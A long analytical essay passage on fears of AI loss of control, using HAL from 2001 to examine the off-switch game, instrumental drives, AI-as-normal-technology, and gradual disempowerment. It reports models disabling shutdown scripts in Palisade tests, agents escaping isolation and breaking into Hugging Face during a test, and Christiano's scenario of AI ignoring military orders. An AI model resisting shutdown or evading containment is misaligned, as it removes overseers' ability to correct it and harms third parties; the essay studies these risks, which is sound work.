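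Larger stakes can change this. Suppose the robot is still 99% sure, but the pile might contain the only copy of a will, and throwing it out would mean a loss of 500 instead of 10. Acting now yields 4.9, while deferring yields 9.9 − 14.9*e*, so the robot should defer even to an owner who is wrong almost a third of the time. Even a very confident machine can have good reason to ask first if it accounts for how bad a mistake could be.

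The paper also gives a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(*U*) measures how sharply that chance rises as the action gets better for her. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Δ increases when the robot is less sure how good the action is for her, and when she is better at telling good actions from bad ones. It decreases when the robot already has a strong opinion about the action, especially if she often overrules the robot.

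HAL calls itself incapable of error, which leaves no doubt for the crew's judgment to resolve, and it blames human error for the twin computer's contrary diagnosis. Under this formula, a machine that believes both things has a reason to disable its switch even if it is devoted to the crew. HAL has evidence that it is wrong, and a better-designed HAL would treat the twin's diagnosis and the whispered meeting in the pod as further evidence.

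The secret orders made matters worse by giving HAL a fair reason to doubt the judgment of the two men deciding whether to disconnect it, because HAL knew what the mission was for and they did not. Clarke's explanation, which rests on the conflict between truth and concealment, leaves this out. When officials hide the purpose of a task from the people supervising a machine, they give the machine grounds for ignoring those people.

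### What the game leaves unsolved

A robot needs enough doubt that people can correct it, but not so much that it asks about everything and gets little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which changes the game so that chance first sets the value of the action, describes the same balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for anyone building a machine to run a spaceship, and it gives a company selling such machines a reason to prefer confident ones.

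The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, get its information from them and then decide for itself. For example, the household robot could lock the study door and read the papers.

In a LessWrong forum discussion of Russell's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, one commenter says that uncertainty about what people want hardly helps with the parts of the alignment problem they care about. This seems too harsh, because the game does show why a machine might have an incentive to accept correction without a rule forcing it to. But the game assumes a robot that already aims to do what is best for its owner, and giving a machine that aim is a large part of the problem.

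### Must a machine have goals at all?

The case against HAL's designers assumes a machine that has a stable goal and plans how to reach it. Much of what people call AI doesn't fit that description. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of move sequences, but it considered only chess moves, so it could not consider being switched off or act to prevent it. The goal makes Omohundro's chess-playing robot dangerous only because the robot can also act in the world and reason about its own future.

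Even a machine that plans can have limits built into its goal. For example, "Fetch the coffee, and stop if anyone tells you to" is a coherent instruction. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects Omohundro's picture, which it sums up as the goal always justifying the means. Others go further and hold that intelligence brings no drive to survive.

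Omohundro expected pressure to push machines towards single-minded planning, whatever their designers intended. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent must act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value, or it can be exploited. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up petrol and ending up no better off. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such inconsistencies.

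Perhaps it would, but a machine can be consistent and still prefer to stop when told. The LessWrong commenter makes a related objection to Russell, that one could reward a machine for shutting itself off, so the coffee argument can't be a proof about every possible goal. That is correct, and Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for exceptions. Building a useful exception is harder. If the reward for shutdown is too small, the machine still prefers to finish its errand, and if the reward is too large, the machine switches itself off before getting the coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work by Soares and others, which tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, the result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

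A better reply to the objection starts with how developers train AI agents. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded only when it finishes a long task. It will meet obstacles, such as a missing file or a program that crashes, and only the attempts that get past them will earn the reward. Over many rounds, the agent learns to keep at a task and work around whatever blocks it. Nobody has to write a goal into it, or even want it to have one. Fumento, in RealClearMarkets, argues that if a human intervention stands between the system and its reward, the system learns to work around the human too. He compares it to a coffee-delivery robot that looks both ways before crossing the road because it can't deliver the coffee if a truck hits it.

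His conclusion is stronger than the mechanism supports. An agent learns to get round people only if its training included interruptions it could avoid, and if avoiding them earned it more reward. If a shutdown ends the attempt and the agent can't prevent it, training gives it no practice in resisting. The agent might still apply a general habit of overcoming obstacles to being shut down, but only tests on real systems can check that guess. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping when told to, and they have good reason to, because customers don't want a machine that resists being switched off.

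Still, there is real pressure to make agents persistent, because persistence is much of what makes them useful. In 1960, Wiener compared intelligent machines to educated Greek slaves whose Roman masters were less intelligent than they were. The owner wants a servant who is both clever enough to be useful and completely obedient, and Wiener thought he could not fully have both. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to keep going when it meets obstacles, so its developer has to teach it not to treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

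## The case that a HAL-like machine is the wrong thing to fear

People who think HAL is the wrong thing to fear disagree about why. Some doubt that a machine would ever want to survive. Others fear the machine's owner more, blame HAL's orders, or expect institutions to keep such a machine away from the controls. These objections are independent, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

### Would a machine want to survive?

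The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a HAL confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Intelligence helps achieve a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection shaped them in competition with one another, and animals that didn't care about staying alive left few descendants. Computers didn't evolve this way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in a 2019 magazine article, arguing that a machine that never had to evolve has no survival instinct leading it to dominate anyone.

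In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of films. He ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow. But a fear that came from films could still be correct, and Wiener was already warning in 1960, eight years before *2001* came out, about machines that people might not stop in time.

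Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives a better example of people scaring themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. Gefter cites transcripts of the test and calls Harari's version wildly misleading. Her criticism is a good reason to check similar anecdotes, but it doesn't address the argument about goals.

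Bostrom shares Pinker's premise, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But Pinker concludes that a machine without a will to live has no reason to revolt, while Bostrom thinks almost any unfinished goal is reason enough. Pointing out that evolution never gave machines a survival instinct therefore does little to answer Bostrom. Pinker and LeCun need to argue instead that designers will reliably build machines that people can stop. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about engineering that facts about animals don't support.

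An incident in July 2026 shows how far a machine can go in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, the company's models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of the tasks had practically no legitimate solution, and that the agents started hunting for another way to pass. The unfinished task is enough to explain their behaviour, without assuming that they wanted to survive or to rule. But the controls they got round were there to isolate them, not to shut them down, so the incident supports only part of Bostrom's case.

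Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for such agents because it makes software sound like a person and hides the other issues. The objection is fair, but software doesn't have to resemble a person to do damage. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm that the graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer and infected about 6,000 of them within a day, about a tenth of the internet. The worm had no mind and only a few methods, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle can try something new.

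### Is the owner the real danger?

In his 2020 introduction to Dennett's essay, Stork, the editor of the book about HAL, writes that the most pressing dangers of AI will come from deliberate misuse. He expects that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will belong to "some power-hungry human villain using AI" and not to a conscious, evil machine, though he adds, "but who knows?"

If he is right, an obedient machine is not necessarily a safe one. A HAL that followed every order would turn off the sleeping crew's life support if a murderer told it to, when it should refuse. Developers already train language models to refuse some requests for this reason. Each refusal makes misuse harder, but it also means the machine overrules the person using it, which is what frightens people about HAL.

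The usual reply to Stork is that both dangers can be real. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this point about AI worries in general. Clarke's story also depends on both, since officials use HAL to keep a secret and HAL then kills people they never meant to harm.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit Stork's contrast very well. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but it did not intend to attack Hugging Face, and explaining the break-in doesn't require supposing that the agents were conscious or evil. Harm can evidently occur when neither the people nor the machines are villains. The definition of *mens rea* that Dennett quotes could cover such a case, because it lists negligence alongside purpose and belief.

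### Did HAL just need better orders?

The Mondaq commentary, which reads HAL as a badly drafted set of instructions, objects to talk of machines with a will of their own because it lets people escape responsibility: "Ghosts cannot be deposed. Instruction hierarchies can." In Clarke's sequel, the order to make HAL lie carries the signature of an official named Heywood Floyd, who says he knew nothing about it. A lawyer could question Floyd about that order.

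Publishing a machine's instructions also lets outsiders check its behavior against them. Without OpenAI's published rules on which instructions should take precedence, Palisade could not have shown that OpenAI's models were breaking their own design principles.

The commentary's model for published rules is the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless this breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. These laws are clear, ranked and public. Asimov then spent forty years exploring their edge cases in stories that the commentary calls compliance audits.

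Asimov's robots often fail to behave as intended. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The selenium pool is dangerous for the robot, and because the robot was expensive, its makers had strengthened its instinct to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, this instinct exactly balances the order, and the robot runs in circles. The men hadn't foreseen how the robot's laws would combine in that place, though nobody had given it secret or contradictory instructions.

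Asimov later added a law, ranked above the other three, that forbids robots from harming humanity as a whole. A robot that trusted its own judgment of what humanity needs could use this law to justify killing five astronauts. HAL reasons about the mission in much the same way.

Honest orders might have prevented HAL's breakdown, but HAL would still have had an unfinished mission, and so a reason to stay switched on. Its designers could have made accepting disconnection HAL's top-priority rule, but a written rule works only if the machine reliably follows it. Some models in Palisade's tests disabled the shutdown script even when their instructions put complying with shutdown above everything else. Making the developer liable, as the commentary also proposes, would let Poole's family sue and give the developer a reason to test more carefully before launch, but it would not help Poole once he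 was outside the ship.

### Can institutions keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to the HAL picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and expect it to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

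The case rests on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products, which is slow. A better method can appear quickly, but organisations then have to change how they work. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had hardly shown up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around the production line. The need for safety slows development further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they couldn't let a car learn by crashing.

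Narayanan and Kapoor also think that talk of superintelligence focuses on the wrong property. In their view, the important property is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people can decide how much of it a machine gets. They would keep a HAL away from the doors and life support at first, and they expect a system to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions.

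HAL would pass that test, since the 9000 series has a perfect record. A longer trial catches a machine that is clumsy or takes orders too literally, but it is less useful against one that behaves well until somebody threatens to disconnect it. And even if most hospitals and banks adopt AI cautiously, the danger depends on the least cautious organisation that has a capable system.

Others dispute the slow timetable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it from outside will be enough. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. That logic seems right, because a gradual start could lead to several outcomes, and we can't tell from the history of electricity which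 one to expect from AI.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they saw risks as arising mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. The Hugging Face break-in later exposed a weakness in this theory, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, before any slow-moving institution could reject them.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that AI as Normal Technology had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The publication had also underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and so how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

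They kept the theory and still put more faith in *control* (restricting a system from outside) than in further work on *alignment* (changing the system itself so that it is less likely to do harm). They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI did not use them. They now call control an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. This sounds less relaxed than the 2025 essay, which held that keeping control would not require technical breakthroughs.

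Narayanan and Kapoor also take some comfort from the agents' behaviour becoming public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The theory predicts this sort of gradual warning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as saying that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that future swarms of agents could cover their tracks better. Both sides accept that these agents were clumsy, but they disagree about whether companies will improve their controls before the agents get better at hiding, and one incident can't settle that.

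### Do dramatic scenarios distract from present harms?

Some critics go further and say that talk of murderous machines does harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords gave a similar warning about distracted policymakers. The paper also raises the concern that wealthy countries prevent imagined future suffering while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere.

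Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

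Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. That wording mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The catastrophe headlines did frighten people somewhat, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

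| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

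Only one change is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it points toward more concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, but its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

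This is decent evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe simply crowds out other fears. It is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, which doesn't prove there is none. Five headlines are also very limited exposure. The control group had presumably seen plenty of real ones before the experiment, so the comparison can't measure the effect of years of such coverage.

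Campaigners have a different complaint, that talk of extinction doesn't move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work, but their result is at least consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's.

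A survey experiment can't show what happens to funding or legislation. One person can worry about both deepfakes and killer computers, but a foundation has a limited budget and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The people who make these decisions were not the ones rating headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can overlook documented harms. Reporters also choose whom to interview. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that they treat warnings from people inside the industry with awe and label its critics as sceptics.

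The charge is hard to test at this level because somebody would have to follow grants, hearings and bills over several years and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused both the rush to invest in AI and the fear of catastrophe, in which case the two would rise together even if neither caused the other.

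Some laws would serve both concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable when their agents break into other people's systems, which should appeal to anyone who fears HAL and to anyone who only thinks AI companies are careless. Other laws compete for legislators' time. A limit on how powerful a model companies may train does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program, and legislators who spend a session arguing about that limit have less time to address hiring bias.

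## The case that the danger lies in dependence on machines

A machine can do exactly what people ask and still harm them, if they ask so much of it that they can no longer manage without it or overrule it. People who hold this view don't need to assume the machine has its own goals or resists being switched off. They would worry about Discovery even if HAL had stayed loyal, because Bowman and Poole would probably have reached Jupiter less able to fly the ship than when they left.

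### Butler, Forster and Weizenbaum

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then running a sheep station in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". He suggested that machines were evolving much as animals had, with people doing the breeding, and would one day rule the earth. He said people were already spending their lives tending machines, and he called for "war to the death" against every one of them. If people found this impossible, he added, their servitude had already begun. Butler was at least half joking, but his test is a good one because it distinguishes people who choose to keep a machine from people who can't give it up.

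Butler expected the machines to treat people without cruelty, about as well as people treat horses, because the machines would need somebody to feed and mend them.

In his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", E. M. Forster imagined people who fail Butler's test. They live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to the repair committee, but she eventually gets so used to the noise that she takes it for part of the tune. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself. The Machine wears out without ever rebelling, and the people who depend on it die.

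Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to handing over certain decisions even to a machine that works. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain things, such as judging court cases, even if they can. A program can decide, in the sense of calculating a result from rules, but he thought choosing takes judgement, which comes from living a human life.

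He also described how organisations become unable to do without computers. An office that buys a computer to keep up with its paperwork soon takes on work that only a computer could handle. After a few years the office would collapse without the machine, and its managers conclude they had needed one all along.

If a program convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, following Weizenbaum's rule and keeping the human judges would mean sending more innocent people to prison for the sake of a principle. He would presumably answer that a society that considers only the error rate has already given up the kind of judgement he wanted to protect.

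*What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, an essay by Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum in MIT Sloan Management Review, applies much the same argument to present-day AI. It opens with HAL turning on the astronauts, then urges readers to worry instead that they are "unsuspectingly yet willingly" giving up decisions based on their own judgement. Judgement, as the essay uses the word, includes imagination and empathy as well as reasoning, so it always has a moral side. Moser and his colleagues fear that people will stop asking whether a decision is right and ask only whether the calculation behind it is correct.

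Some of the essay's examples are much more serious than others. A household that lets software run the heating has lost little of moral importance, but a personnel department that lets software assess applicants may have stopped asking what it owes them. The essay also treats HAL as a symbol of the wrong fear, though Poole gives up some of his own judgement when he doubts his test equipment before he doubts the computer.

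### Skill, checking and influence

Warnings about dependence often mix three claims: that individuals lose skills, that institutions lose the ability to check their machines, and that humanity loses influence over its own future. All three could happen in a tax system. A clerk who lets software assess every return forgets how to assess one himself. Once all the clerks have forgotten, nobody in the office would notice if the software misapplied the law. And if the state raises most of its money from automated companies, it has less reason to care what ordinary taxpayers think.

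These losses don't always go together. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they still vote and run their societies. People might also stay as sharp as ever in a world where nobody needed their work, as chess players have since computers overtook them.

The most familiar claim is about skill. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) starts with an office worker who asks an AI to write two sentences declining a meeting, which would take the worker perhaps thirty seconds. As AI improves, people hand over easier and easier tasks. They then get less practice, find the next task harder and hand that over too. Eliav calls this the *delegation feedback loop*.

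The loop is plausible, but Eliav's main numbers don't support it very well. The preprint estimates that the amount of text a reader can take in and use fell from 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026, or from about 12,000 words to about 1,350. (A *token* is the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.) The estimate multiplies three numbers, namely the seconds a person spends on a document, the tokens read per second, and a factor for how well the reader absorbs them:

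2004: 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0 ≈ 16,000

2026: 284 × 5.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1,800

Reading speed is the same in both years, so the whole decline comes from the other two numbers, which Eliav describes as modelling estimates. They are based on researchers' measurements of how long office workers stayed on one screen. The average fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds by 2016–2020, where it levelled off. ChatGPT came out in 2022, after the decline had stopped, so AI assistants can't explain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI assistants now weaken people's skills.

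Another problem is that many institutions rely on the same few machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a company's own software call a model. People tend to make different mistakes at different times, so one may catch another's. A fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of companies at once, and a company that checks the model's answer with a second copy may get the same mistake again. Bowman and Poole had a similar difficulty because the only other expert on HAL was another 9000 computer, although it disagreed with HAL.

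### Getting what can be measured

Loss of influence is the largest of the three claims and the hardest to test. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early and much-discussed version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described a slow failure that he called "going out with a whimper", and thought that the picture of a powerful, malicious machine taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

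Christiano's argument begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error can't show someone how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell how much crime they prevented. AI developers train systems by trial and error on a huge scale, so he expects AI to improve fastest at whatever people can measure.

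Measures such as profit and the number of complaints work well enough for a while. Companies make a profit mostly by selling people things they want, until systems that are very good at raising profit do so more effectively by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. A police force that aims for fewer complaints can achieve this at first by preventing crime, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

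People would notice and fix some of this by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. Christiano thinks this stops working once the whole system is too complicated for people to reason about directly. Machines would then have to find repairs by trial and error, and they would need a measurable target too. By then, millions of systems pursuing other simple targets would be working against any large repair. Countries could slow down, but he expects those that do to fall behind economically and militarily. He does not expect a clear moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for some time.

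This scenario falls somewhere between the two fears in HAL's story. The machines do what their training rewarded, so in a sense they obey. But Christiano says it would result if developers failed at *intent alignment*, getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. In the second half of his scenario, training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that helps them, and stop when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at the same time. In one version, military leaders give an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it.

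A commenter under the post objected that its quiet tone misleads readers, because the machines would still end up controlling the armies. The objection seems fair, since a country that had lost control of its police and soldiers would be in Bowman's position outside the locked door, even if the loss happened slowly.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its developer intended. No machine has to seize power, and AI doesn't have to improve in sudden jumps. Their argument starts from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, but also because they have needed people to do things for them, which has given people bargaining power.

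Companies need workers and customers, and most customers get their money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall or disappear, and companies have less reason to produce what wage earners used to buy. People also lose their part in deciding what to invest in and what to build, because AI decides faster.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who mistreats them risks unpaid taxes, strikes and an army that refuses to fire on a crowd. A state that taxed automated companies and relied on automated police would have much less to fear from its citizens. It might run efficiently while elections and petitions had less and less effect on what it did.

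Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. An idea that stopped its believers from working or raising children tended to die out with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, calls this a great point, although he doubts much of the rest of the argument. Once AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and nobody's survival depends on human work, harmful ideas could spread without that check.

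People might choose to keep humans in charge, but competition could make that choice hard to sustain. Suppose two insurers sell the same policy, and one pays staff to review every claim its AI marks for refusal. The other skips the review and charges less. Customers move, and the careful insurer has to cut its reviewers or lose the business. Governments may feel the same pressure from rival governments. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how humans might be displaced inside one institution, where their deliberation starts to look slow and expensive next to a machine's and managers sensibly remove it. The paper concerns an imagined government of around 2049, so it explains how this could happen but can't show that it does.

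The areas can also weaken one another. Workers who lose their wages would normally turn to the government, but the government needs them less than it did. They could try to change public opinion, but AI systems owned by the companies that replaced them may produce much of what the public reads. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could even end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

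Butler's example of horses shows how much being cared for depends on being needed. Owners fed and sheltered millions of working horses while there were ploughs and carts for them to pull. After tractors and lorries arrived, the number of horses fell steeply, though people were not hostile to them.

Horses couldn't vote or own land, so a better test is a government that needs its citizens' money less than most governments do. Several of the Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one. Good institutions can apparently outlast part of the need that helped create them. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to teach its children and staff its police, so its example doesn't show what would happen if the state hardly needed them for anything.

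### Would anybody notice and correct it?

The simplest objection is that people can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation as a legal form for AI agents, considers the complaint that these corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that many kinds of disempowerment have political remedies, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, but democracies treat them fairly well, partly because they vote.

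*Reframing AI Loss of Control* explains why the vote may not be enough. Elections limit what a government can do and still stay in office, but the government can also limit what voters can do, for instance by restricting free speech. Voters have been able to resist this partly because a government that jails too many of them soon runs short of workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that protection, so people would keep the right to vote but governments could ignore it more easily.

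Formal power sometimes survives without real power. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or what the money is for. But English kings noticed they were losing their powers and fought to keep them. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649, and its allies drove out another in 1688. People who saw that they were losing power to machines might fight too.

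Owners might also correct the drift. If AI companies earn enormous profits, their shareholders can decide how to use them, and governments can tax them to pay everyone an income. That would address the scenario in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), where gradual loss of control ends with people out of work and unable to afford the basics. It would not satisfy Kulveit and colleagues, because property and benefits both depend on a state that protects them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no wages to fall back on if the state stops protecting her property or paying her benefits.

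Kulveit, writing for himself rather than for his co-authors, has complained that critics tend to answer a problem in one part of society by assuming that another part still works. When he describes how people could lose economic power, critics say the state will share out the wealth. When he explains why the state might stop responding to its citizens, they rely on culture and democratic values. Yet AI reduces the need for people in all of these areas at once. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards fail together. People who start out with money, votes and a free press might use each of these to protect the others.

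A harder objection to answer is that if everyone had a capable, honest AI adviser on their side, they could ask it where things are heading and what to do about it. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding the power. He reasons that somebody must own the companies and command the automated police, and would notice if their machines stopped serving them.

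Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and governments will build and run most AI systems, so those systems will serve the interests of the institutions that run them. An institution's interests sometimes differ from those of its customers or citizens, or even of the person nominally in charge. If a chief executive orders the company's AI to put the public before growth, the board may replace him. A person's own wishes also conflict. An AI adviser that follows someone's wish for a quiet life might never urge him to join the protest that would have protected him.

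The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A world in which a few hundred people own the machines and everyone else has no bargaining power would be a disaster for nearly everyone, whether or not it counts as the disempowerment of humanity. But someone who expects power to collect in a few hands will want limits on those people, while someone who expects nobody to be in control will want institutions to keep depending on human workers and officials.

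Sociologists might object that society would not let all this happen so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A rumour, for example, can ruin a sound bank by prompting its customers to withdraw their money. Fear of losing out to AI could therefore produce strikes, bans and political conflict well before AI can do everyone's job. Jedlička calls such a break in society a *social singularity*.

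This is a real gap, since people have refused profitable technologies and practices before. Industrial countries banned child labour although it was cheap. But those bans also gave them better-educated workers, so they probably didn't lose much. Keeping people in jobs that AI does better, by contrast, might be a lasting economic cost. Opposition can also fail. Christiano's scenario already includes popular pushes for reform and countries that try to slow AI down, and he expects the reformers to aim at the wrong things. Many people who worry about AI also use it anyway.

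Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people would lose an important source of bargaining power if AI could do nearly all their work. Their case that nothing would replace that bargaining power is much weaker, because it depends on predictions about how voters, owners and governments would behave in conditions nobody has seen.

### Where the risk literature puts dependence

Researchers now include dependence in their main surveys of AI risk, though they disagree about how high to rank it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries. The report puts loss of control under malfunctions and "risks to human autonomy" under systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market. The two fears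 HAL raises therefore have separate chapters of about the same length, with eight pages for loss of control and seven for autonomy, the same number as for cyberattacks.

Page counts are a crude guide to importance, and the report does not recommend particular policies. Its writers would have struggled to agree on a ranking anyway, because they include David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*; Davidson, who doubts its argument; and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks people can keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies.

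Bengio and colleagues write that governments face a dilemma: they may adopt useless rules if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Dependence makes waiting riskier than usual because, unlike a break-in by AI agents, which has an identifiable date and victim, it can grow unnoticed. An office that has slowly lost the ability to check its software may not find out until the software fails.

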